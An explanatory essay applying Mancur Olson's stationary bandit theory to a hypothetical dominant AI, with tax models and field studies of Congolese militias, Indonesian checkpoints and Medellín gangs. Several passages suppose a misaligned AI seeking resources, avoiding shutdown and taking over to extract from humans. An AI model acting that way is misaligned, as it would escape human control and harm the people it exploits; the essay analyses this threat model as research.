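# Stationary bandit theory and whether a dominant AI would tax humans rather than plunder them

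## What is stationary bandit theory, and why apply it to AI?

Stationary bandit theory, from political economy, explains why a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects may still protect them. The American economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compared two kinds of thief. A roving bandit takes what he can and moves on, with no stake in what his victims produce later, like a gang that empties a village granary and rides to the next valley. A stationary bandit monopolises theft in one territory and steals through regular taxation, like a warlord who drives off the other gangs and collects a share of each harvest. Olson argued that the thief who settles ends up richer, that his victims do too, and that government over large populations normally began this way.

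A few writers have since applied Olson's argument about rulers to an artificial intelligence so powerful that people could neither punish nor remove it.

### Feng and the White Wolf

Olson came to the idea while reading a book about a Chinese warlord. Warlords controlled much of China in the 1920s. Each led an armed band, conquered territory, appointed himself its lord, taxed the people heavily and pocketed much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang (now spelled Feng Yuxiang), stood out for using his army to suppress bandits, and Olson credits him with defeating the fairly large force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Olson wrote that most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits.

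Why would people prefer Feng to a roving bandit? A roving bandit at least goes away, while Feng robbed the same people on a schedule, year after year, and had no more right to their grain than any other armed man.

The anecdote simplifies the history. Nobody in the 1920s was choosing between these two men, because White Wolf, whose name was Bai Lang, was dead by the late summer of 1914, as The China Project's *White Wolf* recounts. The warlords divided the country only after President Yuan Shikai died in 1916. Bai Lang was also not purely a plunderer. A folk song praised him for robbing the rich and helping the poor, and in one attack in Anhui province he ordered his men to spare labourers, artisans and the disabled. But his troops also massacred Muslims at Taozhou, in the north-west, and turned the local people against him.

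Feng is also an awkward example. *A Tale of Two Warlords*, published by the Association for Asian Studies, says his soldiers paid for what they requisitioned and rarely abused civilians, but he also preached Christianity and nationalism to them, and people remember him for campaigning against foot binding. Peasants may have liked him for reasons that have little to do with a thief's long-run income. The same article compares him with Zhang Zongchang, a former bandit who governed Shandong province from 1925 to 1928. Zhang ruined the province even though he held it for three years. Its currency became nearly worthless, and its schools collapsed for lack of money. Zhang's case is compatible with Olson's theory, which concerns rulers who *expect* to stay, because a warlord with enemies on every side may not. Still, the story of Feng and White Wolf illustrates Olson's argument but is poor evidence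 for it. Olson offered no measure of what Feng's subjects thought, so the argument has to rest on its logic.

### Why the thief who stays takes less

A hypothetical village harvests 100 sacks of grain a year. The villagers need 60 sacks for subsistence, which means staying alive and able to work. The other 40 are surplus. The whole harvest is the tax base, the output or income from which a ruler can take a share.

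When several gangs raid a village and none of them rules it, each gang takes all it can carry. If the first gang left 60 sacks so that the villagers could live to plant again, the next gang would take those sacks. The villagers who survive stop growing anything they cannot hide, so the next year there are perhaps ten sacks to steal. Olson calls this uncoordinated competitive theft, and it leaves the thieves poor along with everyone else.

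Suppose one gang beats the others and settles. Whatever its leader leaves in the granary now benefits him, since it feeds the people who will grow next year's crop. If he takes three sacks in every ten, the villagers have a reason to plant the whole field again, because they keep seven of every ten extra sacks. With a harvest of 100 sacks a year, he collects 150 sacks over five years. If he had emptied the granary in the first year and taken ten sacks in each of the next four, he would have 140. The gap grows with every further year. But a bandit who expects to leave after three harvests does better to take everything at once, since plunder brings him 120 sacks by then and taxation only 90.

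Olson argues that the ruler's new position gives him a reason to forbid murder and fight off other gangs. Every villager is a source of income to him, so when a raider kills one, the ruler loses part of each later harvest. Villagers who trust him to take only his share will save and buy tools, which increases the harvest and his share with it. He may even pay for a dyke or a road.

How much an autocrat will spend on public goods such as dykes depends on what Olson called an encompassing interest, a stake in a society's total output large enough that the holder loses noticeably when output falls. An autocrat who collects a third of any rise in income gets a third of the benefit of a new dyke. He will build it if it adds at least three sacks of grain to total output for every sack he uses to build it, so he builds the very good dykes but passes up many others that would benefit society. A typical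 American lobby, by contrast, represents less than one per cent of the country's earning capacity, by Olson's estimate. It can do society a hundred dollars of damage to win one dollar for its members and still come out ahead.

Olson called this process "the first blessing of the invisible hand", after Adam Smith's image for self-interest that unintentionally serves others. He offered it as an alternative to the idea that people first formed governments by agreement. He thought agreement could work in a band of 50 or 100 hunter-gatherers, because each family receives a large enough share of the benefits of peace to make helping to keep it worthwhile. In a society of a million, a person who helps to keep order receives only about a millionth of the benefit of his effort. Olson knew of no large society that had obtained a peaceful order by contract. In his account, whoever could organise the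 most violence imposed order because they profited from it.

The self-interest that leads a bandit to settle down also leads him to take as much as he can over the long run. Olson's autocrat raises the tax until a further rise would shrink output so much that he would collect less. His demands also go beyond personal consumption. Olson mentions the pyramids and the palace of Versailles, but says that autocrats impose heavier costs through their appetite for armies, prestige and larger domains. He compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water and protection, and objected to the common picture of such a state as a predator, like a wolf that preys on elk. The rancher comparison is less comforting than it first seems, because ranchers raise cattle for slaughter.

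### An AI in the ruler's place

The usual worry about very powerful AI starts with an argument about resources. Thompson (2026), an economist who tries to apply Olson's logic to AI, sets out this argument in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* before disputing its conclusion. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, because specifying every step of a task in advance is impractical. Such a system works out its own intermediate goals, and some of these help with almost any final goal. An AI assigned to clean a factory does better if it can get the supplies it needs, and one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example, does better with more metal. Both do better if nobody turns them off. The instrumental convergence thesis, as writers on AI safety call it, is that AIs with very different final goals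 would tend to seek resources, self-preservation and self-improvement.

This is mostly reasoning about what would be useful to an agent, though Thompson also points to experiments in which today's much weaker systems pursue such subgoals or show some interest in them. Neither the reasoning nor the experiments settle what a dominant AI would do with people. Many writers give a grim answer. They suppose that the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended, and that it is a superintelligence, far more able than the best humans. People own metal, land and power stations. Buying these things would cost the AI something, and nobody could punish it for stealing them, so it would steal them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opinion, describes a camp that thinks nobody can predict in detail what an escaped superintelligence would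 do, but that tends to forecast an outcome incompatible with human life.

Olson's argument bears on the last step of that reasoning, from "it could take everything" to "it would take everything". A dominant AI is an AI, or a united group of AIs, that no human or rival can punish or remove. A system that ran the factories and the armies and kept copies of itself in more places than anyone could search would qualify, but not a chatbot whose owner can switch it off, or one of several AIs strong enough to hurt each other. Thompson assumes that the AI gives human welfare no weight, as Olson did with his bandit, who spares the village because an empty village pays no tax. If the same holds for a dominant AI, people have a reason to expect restraint from it even if nobody has taught it to care about them. Thompson concludes that a sufficiently patient dominant AI would tax rather than plunder.

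The theory may suit an AI better than it suits a human tyrant. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), doubted that real dictators behave like the profit-maximisers of Olson's model. Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power, or something stranger, and a ruler with such aims can ruin his own tax base without regarding it as a mistake. An AI that wanted resources to make paperclips would be closer to Olson's assumption, because it would have no pride to satisfy and any resources lost to bad policy would set back its goal. This holds only if the instrumental convergence thesis is right about what such an AI wants, and an AI could turn out to have strange aims too.

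The bandit's restraint protects only what people have yet to produce, because taking too much today reduces only future output. It doesn't protect things that already exist and would remain if the people were gone, such as land. Feng could not have farmed his province without farmers, but a dominant AI might have machines to work the land, and it might want the land under a village more than anything the village grows. This is part of the fear that Thompson reports, that people use resources the AI wants and are themselves made of useful material.

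Like Olson's theory, *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a hopeful answer and disputes the premise that such an AI would turn its power against people (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever humans can). It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory and expects the AI to cooperate with humans or keep out of their way. But it reasons from how *mutually* powerful agents come to coexist. A dominant AI faces nobody of comparable power, so the argument doesn't cover the case that Olson's is meant to address.

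Two questions then decide what the theory is worth to the people living under such a ruler. The first is how much the ruler would leave them, since "some" could mean very different amounts. In the village of 100 sacks, a ruler who takes 30 leaves people a little to save or enjoy, while one who takes 40 leaves them only enough to stay alive and keep working. Both are stationary bandits, and both can have strong reasons to keep the raiders out.

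The other question is what happens if people produce nothing worth taking. Olson wrote that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to subjugate another tribe or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough above subsistence to justify guarding them. He cited a survey of ethnographic accounts in which slaves are almost absent among the simplest societies and rather common among more advanced agricultural ones, where people produced enough to be worth ruling. *The Intelligence Curse* applies the same reasoning to powerful humans and institutions in a world with AGI. It argues that once their wealth no longer comes from taxing human labour, they lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as governments rich in natural resources neglect their citizens today. A dominant AI that could do all the work itself would have even less use for human taxpayers.

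## How much does a self-interested ruler take?

Olson's settled bandit leaves his subjects something, but that could be almost anything from a comfortable living to too little to eat. To quantify it, Olson and the economist Martin McGuire turned the argument into a mathematical model in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996).

In their model, the ruler chooses a tax rate and how much to spend on public goods, which here means anything that makes the whole territory more productive, such as roads, courts or defence. More spending raises output, but a higher tax rate lowers it because people who keep less of what they produce have less reason to produce it. The ruler keeps the tax revenue left after paying for the public goods, and he makes both choices to maximise that amount.

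This depends on strong assumptions. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, lists those in a later version of the model: the ruler moves first, knows how people will respond to whatever he announces, and holds power indefinitely without spending anything to keep it. No human king has ever been so secure, though a dominant AI would come closer.

### The revenue-maximising rate

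Hold public spending fixed for the moment. Olson thought that the ruler's best tax rate shouldn't depend on it anyway.

In a simple model, a society's output is 1 without taxes and (1 − t)^e when the ruler takes a share t. People keep the share 1 − t, and e measures how strongly they cut output as that share shrinks. If e is 1, output is proportional to the share they keep, so a 50 per cent tax halves it. The same tax reduces output by three quarters if e is 2, but by only 16 per cent if e is 0.25.

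The ruler's revenue is the rate times the output:

R = t(1 − t)^e

A small rise in t gives him a larger share of a smaller harvest. Which effect wins depends on the slope of the revenue curve:

dR/dt = (1 − t)^(e − 1) × [1 − (1 + e)t]

The bracket is positive at low rates, so raising the tax brings in more. It reaches zero at t = 1/(1 + e), and above that rate he collects less the more he demands. This is the revenue-maximising rate. Three values of e give very different results, all as shares of untaxed output and rounded:

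| e | Tax rate | Output | Ruler gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The ruler is the same man in every row. He is as greedy in the first as in the last, and his army is no weaker. He takes a third in one place and four fifths in another because of what people do when he taxes them. At the revenue-maximising rate, people always keep exactly e times what the ruler gets, so subjects who shrug and carry on working end up with the worst deal. Those who down tools keep more, although more than half of what they could have produced is gone. (They also have more free time, which the table leaves out.)

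The formula does not set aside what people need to survive. The village from the previous section, which needed 60 of its 100 sacks to stay alive, could not survive under any of these three rulers, so the numbers only make sense for a society that produces many times what it needs. The formula also assumes that the ruler takes a share of output. If he could impose a lump-sum charge, a fixed amount owed no matter how much someone works, or force people to work, he would lose this reason for restraint.

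The revenue curve is almost flat near its peak. When e is 1, a ruler who taxes at 45 per cent instead of 50 loses only 1 per cent of his revenue, while his subjects keep 21 per cent more. So a ruler with even a slight concern for his people would treat them noticeably better than the table suggests. But taxing at 55 per cent also loses him only 1 per cent, and it leaves his subjects 19 per cent worse off, so any small additional motive for taking more from them can lead him to tax beyond the peak.

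Economists estimate e for real people by comparing their taxable income before and after a change in tax rates. In an example from Usher's *How High Might the Revenue-maximizing Tax Rate Be?* (2014), raising the rate from 30 to 34 per cent shrinks taxable income from $100 billion to $95 billion, so e is 0.875 and revenue peaks at a rate of about 53 per cent. Usher also collects published estimates of the peak, which range from 25 to 100 per cent, but he warns that they rest on different assumptions and aren't really comparable.

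His deeper complaint is that e may vary with the tax rate, so the whole curve can't be inferred from one point. In one of his models, people earn a fixed income and respond to taxes only by hiding some of it, which costs more the more they hide. When hiding is cheap, revenue peaks at a low rate. When it is expensive enough, revenue keeps rising until the tax reaches 100 per cent. In the borderline case, a ruler who taxes at 100 per cent collects half of all income, while people waste a quarter on concealment and keep the remaining quarter. An economist who studied that society at a 20 per cent tax and assumed a constant e would put the peak at about 70 per cent.

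The ruler's strength therefore matters only through its effect on people's options. Better inspectors make it harder to hide output, which raises the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. If people couldn't hide anything and kept producing whatever the rate, he could take everything.

Usher shows that people may work more when a ruler taxes them. If they want goods and free time in fixed proportions, a tax leaves them short of goods, and they give up free time to make up for it. Revenue then rises with the tax rate up to 100 per cent. The result changes if the government hands the money back, since people no longer have a loss to make up, but a bandit keeps it. So even a perfectly rational ruler has reason to restrain himself only if people respond to higher taxes by producing less, or at least by hiding more from him.

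### What the ruler spends on public goods

The tax rate also determines how much the ruler builds. Olson's autocrat collects a third of any gain, so he stops building when the last sack he spends adds only three sacks to total output. Three is the reciprocal of one third, and Olson calls this the reciprocal rule. Azfar and McGuire, in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, write that if the tax rate is T, the last unit of public spending must add 1/T to output.

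A ruler who takes half of output stops building when the last unit he spends adds two units to output, and one who takes 80 per cent stops when it adds 1.25. So at any given level of output and with the same projects available, the ruler in the table who takes the largest share is also the most willing to build. But his subjects keep little of the gain. If a new dyke adds 300 sacks to the harvest, they keep 60 under a ruler who takes 80 per cent, compared with 200 under one who takes a third.

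The reciprocal rule also applies to taxation. At the revenue-maximising rate of one third, the last sack the ruler demands reduces total output by three sacks. He bears a third of that loss, which cancels the sack he gained, so he raises the rate no further. His subjects bear the other two sacks.

Azfar and McGuire call a government that taxes only to pay for public goods a consensual democracy. Suppose that untaxed output is twice the square root of public spending, so that there is no output without some public order, and that e is 1. The self-interested ruler taxes at 50 per cent and spends half the revenue on public goods. Output is 0.25, of which people keep about 0.13. The consensual democracy taxes at 25 per cent but spends more than twice as much on public goods, because it spends all its revenue and has a larger output to tax. Output is 0.56 and people keep 0.42, more than three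 times what they keep under the self-interested ruler. The exact figures depend on the formula chosen for the example, but Azfar and McGuire report as a general result that the autocrat always taxes more and ordinarily provides fewer public goods.

McGuire found an exception when he modeled people as choosing how much to work. Heavy extraction can then shrink the tax base so much that the ruler invests more in public goods than a gentler government would, to recover some of the loss.

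Could people make up the shortfall themselves? Azfar and McGuire asked what would happen if an autocrat allowed a province to elect its own government, with the right to levy further taxes and spend them locally. They proved that it would do nothing. Take the ruler who charges one third. If the province taxes its people one more sack to extend the dyke, the longer dyke adds three sacks to output, but the extra tax discourages people from producing three. Output ends up where it started and the people are one sack poorer. The autocrat has already pushed taxes so high that even a government devoted to its citizens can't improve on his arrangements by taxing them further. (Neighbours who each agree to dig for a week would escape this problem, since their contribution doesn't grow with their income.)

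### Taxing past the peak

So far, the ruler's only income has been taxes. Many rulers also earn money from their own estates or businesses, and one might expect this to make them gentler.

McGuire and Olson found that a ruling majority in a democracy sets a lower tax rate than an autocrat would. Like the bandit, the majority can tax everyone and keep the proceeds. But its members also earn incomes in the market, so when taxes shrink the economy, they lose earnings as well as tax revenue. A majority that earns a large enough share of all income stops redistributing to itself and provides the ideal level of public goods. Leaving public spending aside, and with e at 2, the majority stops redistributing once it earns a third of all income.

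The economist Daron Acemoglu reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ruling elites. Acemoglu (2006), in *A Simple Model of Inefficient Institutions*, described three motives for damaging taxes: to raise revenue, to make inputs cheaper, and to hold on to power. Acemoglu (2026), in his MIT lecture notes *Economic Policy under Nondemocratic Institutions*, works through each motive in a society with three groups. The elite holds power and runs businesses, the middle class runs businesses but has no power, and workers supply labour to both. The elite taxes what the middle class produces.

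If labour is so plentiful that the tax has no effect on wages, the elite cares only about revenue and, like Olson's bandit, taxes at the peak of the curve. Acemoglu's revenue formula is the one above, with e now depending on how important labour is in production.

When labour is scarce, the elite and the middle class bid for the same workers. Taxing middle-class firms reduces what they can pay, so wages fall and the elite's firms can hire for less. Economists call this factor price manipulation. Acemoglu shows that, to lower wages, an elite would set the highest tax rate it could even if it received none of the revenue.

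An elite that wants both revenue and cheap labour sets a tax rate above the one that maximises revenue. Suppose the revenue-maximising rate is 50 per cent, the elite's firms employ half the workforce and all the tax reaches the elite. By Acemoglu's formula, the elite then taxes its middle-class competitors at 67 per cent. Compared with the 50 per cent rate, this reduces the elite's tax revenue by about a ninth, the output of middle-class firms by a third and wages by more than half. Much of the harm therefore falls on workers, who pay no tax.

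Owning businesses restrains McGuire and Olson's majority because it pays the same tax rate as everybody else, so a tax that discourages work also reduces its own earnings. Acemoglu's elite isn't restrained in this way, because it can tax its competitors without taxing itself, and it gains when they buy less labour. The same reasoning would apply to land, fuel or anything else that the ruler needs to buy and his subjects also want.

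The ruler's motive also affects whether he wants his subjects to become more productive. If he wants only revenue, he would like them to invest in better tools, and would promise them lower taxes if he could bind himself to keep the promise. A ruler who wants cheap labour would rather they didn't invest, because more productive competitors would bid wages up again.

A ruler may also have trouble making a credible promise to keep taxes moderate. If he sets the rate after farmers have planted, a higher tax can no longer discourage them from planting that crop. Acemoglu shows that a ruler who considers only the current crop will then charge the maximum every year. The farmers expect this and plant little. A ruler who values future revenue enough can avoid this outcome by keeping to a moderate rate, as long as the farmers would stop planting if he ever broke his promise.

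### Rulers who fear their subjects

Acemoglu's third motive is the elite's fear of losing power. If the middle class is more likely to seize power as it grows richer, the elite taxes it past the rate that raises the most revenue, to keep it poor. In Acemoglu's model, the tax rises with the elite's income from natural resources, because whoever takes power also gets that income. It also rises with the state's ability to collect taxes, which makes holding power more valuable, an effect he calls the "dark side" of state capacity.

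But fear of losing power can also hold taxes down. *Modelling a self-interested political elite*, a section of CORE Econ's economics textbook, describes a dictator who must spend $5 million a year on basic services and keeps the rest of the taxes he collects. If he kept nothing, he could expect ten years in office. The more he takes, the sooner his subjects or his generals remove him, and each extra $10.5 million in annual taxes shortens his expected rule by a year. If he collects $89 million a year, he lasts two years and keeps $168 million in total. He keeps the same total if he collects $26 million a year and lasts eight years. He does best by collecting $57.5 million a year, which gives him five years in office and a total of $262.5 million.

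Fear of being overthrown can lead a ruler to tax less or more, depending on what he thinks would bring him down. The textbook dictator fears people who are angry about taxes, so he taxes them less, while the elite in Acemoglu's model fears people with enough money to challenge it, so it taxes them more. Real rulers presumably fear both, and we can't tell from either model which fear is stronger in a particular country.

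The textbook dictator also holds back for a different reason than the ruler in McGuire and Olson's model. Nobody in his country produces less when he raises taxes, so only the risk of removal restrains him. Without that risk, he would have no reason to stop raising them. A dominant AI, which by definition nobody can remove, would lack this reason for restraint, but it would also have no need to keep people poor for its own safety. It would still have to account for people producing less when it takes more.

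A ruler who is too easy to remove causes a different problem. In *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (Acemoglu 2005), people can hide their output from the ruler but lose part of it by doing so. If hiding wastes a fifth of the output, people hide everything once the tax rises above 20 per cent, so the ruler can't tax more than that. If hiding wastes almost nothing, he can collect almost nothing, and he has no reason to build roads whose benefits he'll never share. If hiding wastes too much, he taxes so heavily that people stop investing. Acemoglu finds the same pattern when people can replace the ruler instead of hiding output from him. In both versions, the economy does best under a ruler of moderate strength, who can collect enough to have a reason to provide public goods but not so much that people stop producing.

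Economic growth can threaten a ruler. Park (2024), in *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, asks why South Korea's dictators built up an economy that eventually led to their loss of power, when they could have kept the country poor and their rule secure, as in North Korea. In his model the tax rate is fixed, and the dictator decides how much of the revenue to keep and how much to invest in infrastructure. More infrastructure creates more skilled jobs. Parents then spend more on education so their children can compete for those jobs, and educated children are more likely to hold democratic values and join an uprising. Investment therefore increases both what the dictator can take in later years and the chance that he will lose power before then.

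Park finds that such a dictator invests heavily while the country is poor, because there is little to steal yet and few people would rise against him. As the country grows richer, he invests less and takes more for himself. Park sees this pattern in South Korea and the Soviet Union. In his account, the South Korean ruler Park Chung-hee pursued efficiency in his early years but performed worse after he changed the constitution in 1972 to secure his long-term rule, while Stalin's circle put industrial growth first and later Soviet leaders turned to personal enrichment. These examples fit the model but don't test it, since the Soviet economy, for example, had many other reasons to slow down.

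In Park's model, a dictator who looks further ahead invests less in his territory, because slower growth keeps him in power longer. Olson expected such a ruler to invest more. Park's result depends entirely on the threat from the middle class. Without that threat, the dictator treats the country as an investment. The economy keeps growing if the expected returns are high, but if investment costs too much for what it brings in, he takes what he can and lets the country decline.

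## Do human rulers behave as the theory says?

We can learn about a dominant AI from human rulers only if we know why those rulers took less than they could. A warlord may do so because he fears that his subjects might revolt or that a rival might win them over, but a dominant AI would have neither to fear. A warlord may also take less because whatever he leaves in the village will bring him more next year, which is the motive Olson's argument relies on.

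Rulers lose revenue when their subjects leave, so the threat of flight can restrain them, but only if the subjects have somewhere else to go. The threat wouldn't work against an AI that controlled every place people could reach.

Most rulers have both reasons to hold back, and historians can rarely tell which one mattered. The best tests come from places where armed men live off civilians today and something outside their control suddenly changes what they can gain.

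### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

In the 1990s the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo lost control of much of the country's east. Militias, foreign-backed groups and the government's own soldiers have run protection rackets there since. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied when such groups settle down to tax. Some come close to being governments. In 2017 a militia called the NDC-R controlled 108 villages, conducted censuses to collect a monthly poll tax, punished theft and tax evasion, and had its own anthem. It also charged businesses 10 per cent of their turnover, a rate it had chosen to compete with the Congolese state's. The militia therefore limited this tax because it feared a rival, whereas a dominant AI would have no competing tax collector.

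The study compares coltan, a bulky ore used in electronics, with gold. Porters carry coltan out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can block the path, inspect the load and demand a share. A gold miner finds between 0.1 and 10 grams a day, which is easy to hide.

Both minerals became much more valuable for reasons that had little to do with Congo. In 2000, after Sony announced a new PlayStation that used coltan, the price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe investment. To find out how armed groups responded, Sánchez de la Sierra sent survey teams to 239 villages connected to 411 mines. The teams spent a week in each village and reconstructed its history year by year from what elders and households remembered. Decade-old memories will contain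 mistakes, though the teams cross-checked them against private interviews.

When the coltan price rose, armed groups took over coltan mines, taxed the output as it left and protected the miners. They did so mainly near airstrips, because coltan leaves the region by plane. When the gold price rose, they settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money. They taxed the food markets there, set up offices to collect the taxes, and sold work permits at the mines. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of taxation, territorial control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much places and years typically differ). Doubling the gold price raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33 standard deviations.

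These effects are modest, but they match the direction Olson's theory predicts. Armed men settled where they could collect a share of something valuable. The coltan boom also led them to dismantle their tax offices and courts in villages near coltan mines, much as a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from resources such as oil, neglects to tax its people's work.

Gold miners avoided having a customs post at the mine because nobody could see how much gold they had found. A dominant AI with good sensors could probably see it and, as in Usher's models, tax them more.

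Höijer has objected that Olson's theory doesn't explain how a bandit comes to settle. A gang has to defeat its rivals before it benefits from restraint, and in Congo this was violent. In 2000 the share of coltan municipalities that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points for gold municipalities. The groups that fought over the mines already had soldiers and commanders, so this evidence shows where existing groups settle but not how they first form. Olson's theory has the same gap when applied to AI. It describes how an AI might behave once it is dominant, but people could suffer a great deal while it was becoming dominant.

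### Did the people under them benefit?

Olson claimed that the settled bandit's victims end up richer too. To test this, Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive where the groom's family pays a bride price) and migration into the village. Compared with villages that had no settled ruler, the index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia and 0.32 higher under Congolese army units. It was no higher under groups that represented foreign interests.

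Because rulers may choose villages that are already doing well, he also looked at a 2003 peace agreement, after which many armed groups withdrew from the villages they held. In this comparison, the estimated benefit of having a militia was 0.71 standard deviations, and there was again no reliable benefit from the main foreign-backed group.

The outside groups guarded the mines they held in 62 per cent of years, about as often as the militias did. They seem to have kept any gains from this protection. That is consistent with the theory, in which a ruler can increase output and take the whole increase.

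Sánchez de la Sierra explains the difference by arguing that militias and the army cared somewhat about the population, while the outsiders didn't. But the gains under militias came mostly from large regional militias, which households regarded as legitimate in only 20 per cent of cases, hardly more than the 17 per cent for outside groups. The outsiders may instead have taken more because they expected to be driven out sooner. If Sánchez de la Sierra is right, though, the result is discouraging for people under a dominant AI that gives their welfare no weight, because the outside groups are the closest human equivalent to such an AI.

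### What happened when taxing became impossible

One of these outside groups, the FDLR, provides the most direct test of whether self-interest leads armed groups to show restraint. The FDLR is a rebel group that grew out of the Rwandan forces responsible for the 1994 genocide. It has weak ties to the Congolese population and a reputation as one of the most brutal groups in the region. Yet by 2009 it was taxing nearly all the villages in one chiefdom, an area about the size of Rhode Island. It ran courts in most of these villages and rarely attacked them.

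In March 2009 about 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers began an operation to drive the rebels out. The rebels retreated into a nearby forest. They could no longer hold the villages and collect taxes, but the army's control was loose enough for them to come back at night. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021), in *On the Ends of the State*, compared these villages with others. Average poll tax revenue fell from about $475 per village a year to $44. Before the operation, the rebels had pillaged 9 per cent of the villages in a typical year. Afterwards that share rose by 23 percentage points relative to other villages.

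One fighter told Henn and colleagues that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it". They found little support for other explanations of the raids, such as revenge on villagers who had helped the army. Attacks meant as punishment didn't rise significantly, and attempts to retake territory didn't rise. The FDLR didn't pillage significantly more in other places it held, and other armed groups didn't attack these villages more often.

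The test is small, covering one operation and roughly 18 villages that the rebels had ruled. It also can't distinguish a ruler who expects to leave soon from one who has already lost the ability to tax. Under either explanation, the rebels had spared the villages for the sake of later revenue and stopped sparing them when that revenue disappeared. Their earlier restraint had been limited. Villagers under the FDLR thought it protected them effectively in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for villages elsewhere.

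An AI could show the same kind of restraint, since the FDLR didn't need to care about the villagers to leave their cattle alone. Nobody could drive out a dominant AI as the army drove out the rebels, but it could still lose its revenue from people if machines did people's work more cheaply.

*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, a later version of the study, adds that the plunder didn't follow when the government negotiated with rebels instead of attacking them. But the negotiations damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

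### Many extortionists on one road

Olson expected several thieves who prey on the same people to do more damage than one. *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009) tested a version of this idea on truck routes in Indonesia, where police and soldiers at checkpoints demanded money from drivers.

Suppose that a free road would carry one unit of traffic and that traffic falls in step with the total toll, reaching zero when the toll is 1. An officer who runs the only checkpoint earns most by charging 0.5. With several independent checkpoints, each officer ignores the revenue that the others lose when his toll keeps a truck at home. The best toll for each of n officers is then 1/(n + 1), which gives these results:

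| Checkpoints | Each charges | Total toll | Traffic | Combined revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With nine officers, drivers pay almost twice as much per trip as with one, and the officers together collect only about a third as much. If a single commander set all the tolls, the total toll per trip would stay at 0.5 however many checkpoints he had.

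The end of a civil war allowed Olken and Barron to test this. Under a 2005 peace agreement, the Indonesian government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from the province of Aceh, and many of their checkpoints disappeared. The roads continue into North Sumatra, where nothing had changed. Surveyors rode along on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments, which came to about $40 per trip, or 13 per cent of the trip's cost.

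On the western route, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell from about 30 per trip to two or three. Officers in North Sumatra responded by charging more. For every 1 per cent fall in the number of checkpoints along the route, the average payment there rose by 0.54 to 0.81 per cent. Olken and Barron estimate that when the number of checkpoints on the two main routes fell by 80 per cent, drivers' total payments at them fell by only 51 per cent.

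Most of these estimates can't rule out that someone coordinated the tolls, but a separate comparison of districts within Aceh suggests that the officers mostly set their own.

A lone extortionist limits his demands here because fewer trucks mean less money for him, so the result could carry over to AI. If it does, people would be better off under one dominant AI, or a group that set its demands jointly, than under several AIs that each took its own share of the same income.

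But a single extortionist isn't necessarily gentle. The officers charged more for newer trucks and valuable cargo, and a visible gun raised the payment by about 17 per cent. On the western route, they also charged about 16 per cent more at the end of a trip than at the beginning, when the driver still had many other officers to pay. An extortionist who knew exactly what each trip was worth to the driver could charge slightly less than that, so every truck would still run but the drivers would keep almost nothing. A dominant AI might know enough about people to do this.

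### Why gangs in Medellín charge so little

Medellín, in Colombia, has more than 350 neighbourhood gangs known as combos. Many of them stop fights, punish thieves, collect debts and charge a weekly fee that residents call a *vacuna*, or vaccine. Among businesses that pay, the typical fee is about 3 per cent of profits, half of what they pay in city taxes. These gangs look like a very moderate form of Olson's stationary bandit.

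Several gang leaders gave a different explanation when Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups for *Gang rule* (2024). They said the fees weren't the main reason they governed. The gangs earn far more from selling drugs. A quiet neighbourhood gives the police less reason to visit, and the leaders believed grateful residents wouldn't inform on them. One member said his gang avoided charging grocers who seemed likely to report it to the police.

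People who run protection rackets have reasons to describe themselves as public servants, so Blattman and colleagues looked for a test that didn't depend on what the gangs said. In 1987 the city redrew its districts, which left some blocks closer to their police station and municipal offices than similar blocks across the new border. The city then greatly expanded its police force. In 2019, residents of blocks that were 400 metres closer to these services reported 23 per cent more gang rule, though they should have reported less if gangs governed only where the state was absent. Some evidence suggests that this happened mainly near profitable drug markets. No data exist on which gangs controlled which blocks before 1987, so the result depends on assuming that the city didn't draw its borders around gang territory.

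The survey didn't support the leaders' belief about loyalty. In areas with profitable drug markets, residents thought less of the gangs as gang rule increased, perhaps because they disliked the drug trade itself. But order on the streets could still have kept the police away.

The gangs were much less restrained with people who couldn't help or harm them in this way. Most charged bus and delivery drivers from outside heavily and gave them little in return. Blattman and colleagues also point to El Salvador, where gangs have almost no local drug trade to protect. Those gangs extort residents, provide little order and make no effort to win them over.

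Medellín's low fees are poor evidence that a dominant AI would tax lightly. The gangs keep fees low largely because they fear the police, who can seize their drugs and arrest them. Without the police, a gang would have to consider only how much it could collect from the neighbourhood over time, which might be far more than 3 per cent of profits.

### Whole countries and ruling coalitions

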